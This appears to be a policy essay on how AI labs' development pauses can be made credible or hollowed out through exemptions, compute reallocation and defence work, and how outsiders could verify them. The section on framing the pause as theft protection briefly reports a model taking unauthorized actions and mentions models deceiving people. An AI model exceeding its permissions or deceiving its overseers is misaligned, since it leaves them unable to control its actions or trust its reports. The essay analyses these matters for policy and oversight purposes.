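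A lab that wants to avoid a backlash faces a problem, because anything that reduces what it loses by pausing also makes it easier for a lab that isn't worried to announce the same pause.

Suppose a lab gains $0.5 billion from looking responsible, through recruits, customers and favourable rules. A lab that believes its model is dangerous also expects a broad halt to prevent $1 billion of harm. The halt is therefore worth $1.5 billion to that lab, but only $0.5 billion to a lab that isn't worried.

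| Situation | Direct cost | Expected backlash | Total | Worried lab pauses? | Unworried lab pauses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad halt, hostile officials | $0.8bn | $0.9bn | $1.7bn | No | No |
| Broad halt, reassured officials | $0.8bn | $0.2bn | $1.0bn | Yes | No |
| Narrow halt, reassured officials | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | $0.4bn | Yes | Yes |

When officials are hostile, even a lab that is worried about danger keeps going. If officials are reassured, the worried lab will accept the losses from a broad halt but an unworried lab still won't, so the pause is good evidence of danger. A narrow halt sacrifices so little that a lab would gain from announcing it even if it prevented no harm, which makes it weak evidence of danger.

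These figures are all invented, but they suggest that a lab should try to make a pause less politically damaging before it reduces the amount of work it stops.

The short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines a pause that costs Anthropic two hundred billion dollars. An analyst in the story concludes that a publicity stunt "really doesn't add up" as an explanation. The real delay was much easier to bear, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement.

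### If the pause is only meant to reduce risk

A lab could reply that it is pausing for safety, not to prove anything. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, as one of three things that help people develop advanced AI safely. A lab that pauses for this reason only needs to stop the dangerous work, and gains nothing by stopping harmless work to make the pause look like a bigger sacrifice. The halt to cryptography research was narrow and sacrificed fairly little, but it may have been broad enough if the danger was confined to cryptography.

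Some measures might reduce risk without slowing AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving computing power from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capability research delays them.

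In Gan's baseline case, diverting resources from customers to safety work, and doing most of that work early, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

An official worried about China would like this result, because the lab becomes safer and the country loses no time. But the result depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, and nobody can yet measure that well. Some of the customers who lose service could also be government agencies. And a remaining 51% chance of catastrophe is a strong argument for doing more.

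A narrow halt works only if the lab knows which work is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to reinforcement learning as a source of the trouble in the summer, yet Anthropic's later delay applies to pretraining. Delaying pretraining may be sensible, because a larger pretrained model would make later failures more serious, but it doesn't stop reinforcement learning on the models Anthropic already has.

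The lab may also need other people to believe it. If it wants rivals to match its pause or officials to tolerate it, it has to give them a reason, and it can do that with evidence instead of a large sacrifice. If independent evaluators have checked that evidence, the lab can give up less during the pause and still be believed than if it asked everyone to trust it.

### How each measure can shrink a pause

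**Pre-briefing** gives an agency a chance to bargain for exceptions, which can weaken the pause even if the agency doesn't reject it. The agency might ask the lab to finish a run that is nearly done, spare a team that works on the agency's software, or continue research the agency finds useful. Each request may be reasonable, but after granting several, the lab will find it awkward to refuse another.

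Vague language makes this worse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development means, so opponents attack its supporters for things they don't want, and supporters expect benefits that might never appear. A lab and an official could agree on a "responsible pause" while expecting very different amounts of work to stop. The lab should bring a written list of what will stop, and negotiate about secrecy and wording rather than the list.

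**Government testing** can replace the lab's standard with a weaker one. Once a tester has set a threshold, officials will ask why a lab has stopped below it. Westover criticises a similar system, in which a company must either convince outside auditors that a model is safe or halt until it has dealt with their concerns. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so Westover expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let work continue. Companies would then continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval".

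Westover is writing about an industry-wide rule, but a single lab that tied its pause to CAISI's verdict would have the same problem unless it kept its own threshold for dangers that CAISI doesn't measure.

**Presenting the pause as protection against theft** may lead it to end too soon, once the security work is done. Engineers can finish securing a computing cluster, but it is much harder to tell when a model has stopped deceiving people. In the summer, Anthropic paused some training environments to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed spaces in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, paused new product features, and set "security exit criteria" for each reassigned team.

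These targets were sensible and checkable, but a lab could meet all of them without learning whether its next model will be aligned.

A joint pause can end up limited to what its least willing member will accept. The other labs need that member more than it needs them, so it can demand a shorter pause or more exemptions.

**Continued defence work** can allow frontier development to continue during a pause. Anthropic already has a separate product line for national security customers, Claude Gov, which it introduced in June 2025 for strategic planning and intelligence analysis, according to Fudan University. A lab with such a line could halt commercial training and keep building stronger models for the military. Selling a stronger model to the military does not make it safer, and the lab could later use the same data and training methods in its commercial models.

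Much defence work does not weaken the pause. Before exempting any of it, the lab should ask whether the work would create new abilities or widen the use of a dangerous model.

| Exempt work | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|
| Keeping older models running | Harmless, since they gain no new abilities |
| Fixing software faults and security holes around those models | Harmless, and often makes them safer |
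| Helping agency staff use existing models | Mostly harmless, though it takes engineers away from safety work |
| Adapting an older model to classified documents | Usually minor if the lab caps the computing power |
| Giving agencies a finished model that the public can't use | Acceptable if the danger is public misuse, as with Project Glasswing, but not if the lab can't control the model |
| More reinforcement learning on the newest model for defence | Continues the work that a training pause should stop |
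| Pretraining a stronger model for defence | Defeats the pause |

Classified adaptation is the hardest of these to police. It could mean spending a few days teaching a model military vocabulary or several months making it better at planning cyberattacks, and outsiders without clearances couldn't tell which. A limit on computing power would catch the largest abuses, but a lab can sometimes make a model much more dangerous in one field with fairly little training.

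### Where the freed computing power goes

An exemption can also weaken a pause by giving the lab somewhere to move resources. Suppose a lab spends 50% of its training computing power on pretraining, 30% on later training such as reinforcement learning, and 20% on new versions for defence. If it halts pretraining, the effect depends on what it does with the half that this frees.

| Use of the freed 50% | Pretraining | Later training | Defence versions | Total capability work |
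|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Left idle, or given to safety research | 0% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Half to safety research, half to later training | 0% | 55% | 20% | 75% |
| All to later training | 0% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| All to defence versions | 0% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

If the lab moves all of its pretraining computing power to later training, it can truthfully say that it has halted its largest stage of training while still using as much computing power as before to make its models stronger. Progress would probably still slow somewhat, because later training builds on a pretrained model, and adding more of it to the same model should eventually bring smaller gains.

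Progress can also continue if the lab leaves the freed half idle, because researchers can use small experiments to improve the next large run. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay, with research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate makes it slightly too low.

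A three-day delay is about 3% of the 93-day lead that Raschka calculated, so it would hardly affect the competition with China, which could reassure an official. But if Lifland is right, the delay also gives the world very little extra time before such capabilities arrive, which could disappoint someone worried about safety. The delay could still be worthwhile for the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in the meantime.

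Anthropic's other commitment, not to use a new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days, sounds smaller but may achieve more. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic would have to apply the rule repeatedly, while the pretraining delay happens only once. Even so, an official who ranked the two commitments by length would put the less effective one first.

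A lab could avoid the problem of shifting resources by limiting all capability work instead of one stage. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

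In a conditional version from the Institute for Progress (IFP), policymakers would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running models for customers and building new applications. Officials might accept this more readily than idle chips, since the country would get more use out of the models it already has.

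### Was Anthropic's delay real?

A reader called Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some new models and might now shift the time and compute to later training.

Other readers gave three main replies. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Jacob Young thought that because Amodei had spoken so publicly, someone would blow the whistle if the company was using the delay as cover to race ahead. Afterimage didn't expect Amodei to announce a mostly fake pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because the company would lose people's trust for "very minor gains".

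Dearnaley's reply is the most persuasive. Rojas reported that some of those staff come from reinforcement learning, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted to put all its effort into later training. But we can't tell how much the affected teams' work has slowed without knowing how large the teams are or how much computing power the remaining staff have. AI does a growing share of the research, so staff numbers are a weaker measure of capability work than they used to be.

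Young replies with a tied-hands argument, which would work well against a lie, but Archimedes' story doesn't require one. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue, and never promised that total capability work would fall. If Anthropic moved the compute to later training, an employee would have no broken promise to expose.

Afterimage's argument relies on reputation, and it is least reassuring when the stakes are highest. On that view, Anthropic would be most tempted to fake a pause in the last few months before superintelligence.

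Anthropic's past behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) argued that the labs' chief executives had done almost nothing to slow down since warning about extinction in 2023, and had released stronger models soon after September's calls for a slower pace. Anthropic announced its delay two months after that post, which is some evidence against the argument.

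Others accept that Anthropic means what it says but object to how little it offers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. The comparison was mainly a response to the 14-day wait.

The delay was probably real but small. Anthropic voluntarily postponed a large training run and moved skilled people to safety work. Nobody outside the company has shown that its total capability work fell, and Archimedes' question remains open because the answer depends on compute figures.

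### A checklist for judging a pause

Officials, rivals and the public could use six questions to judge any lab's pause by what it changes. Anthropic's delay shows how much an announcement can leave unanswered.

| Question | A good answer | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Named kinds of work, with a start date | Pretraining of the next frontier model, from November |
| Where do staff and compute go? | Shares before and during the pause | Over 100 staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards; no reported compute figures |
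| What is exempt? | A short list, with a cap on compute | Smaller-scale research continues; existing models stay on sale |
| Who decides on resumption? | An outsider, or a test that the lab fixed in advance | Anthropic |
| What does the lab publish? | Its reasons, resumption condition and progress | Its reasons and minimum length, but no measure of sufficient progress |
| Who can verify it? | Outsiders who can see the computing logs | Possibly its embedded evaluators, though none has reported doing so |

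OpenAI's two-week halt would also get a mixed result, because OpenAI stated conditions for restarting but was the only judge of whether it had met them.

Verification matters most, because a lab could give false answers to the other questions. Computing power is one of the easier things to check. It is measurable, only a few companies have much of it, and outsiders can verify its amount and allocation now or will be able to soon, according to the United Nations (2025). *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example that a lab might one day prove it is using a group of chips only to run models, not to train them, though researchers are still developing the methods.

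Larsen and Dean's proposal relies more on ordinary auditing. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it contributes to capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. Work that helped both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. They warn that without such a check, a lab could follow a restriction on some of its chips and hide or misreport the rest.

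People would argue over what belongs in each category. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in measuring compute create loopholes, and that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reducing risks. A lab might label reinforcement learning as safety research because it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, even if the same training makes the model better at hacking. An evaluator would have to check how the training changed the model's abilities.

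Publishing the figures carries a political risk, because an official could use them to work out how much a pause sets the country back. A lab whose pause is small faces little risk, but one that halts most of its frontier work would give its critics a number to quote. Such a lab could show the detailed logs to an evaluator and publish only the broad shares. It should also start publishing those shares well before it needs to pause, because a figure from the middle of a pause means little without an earlier one to compare it with.
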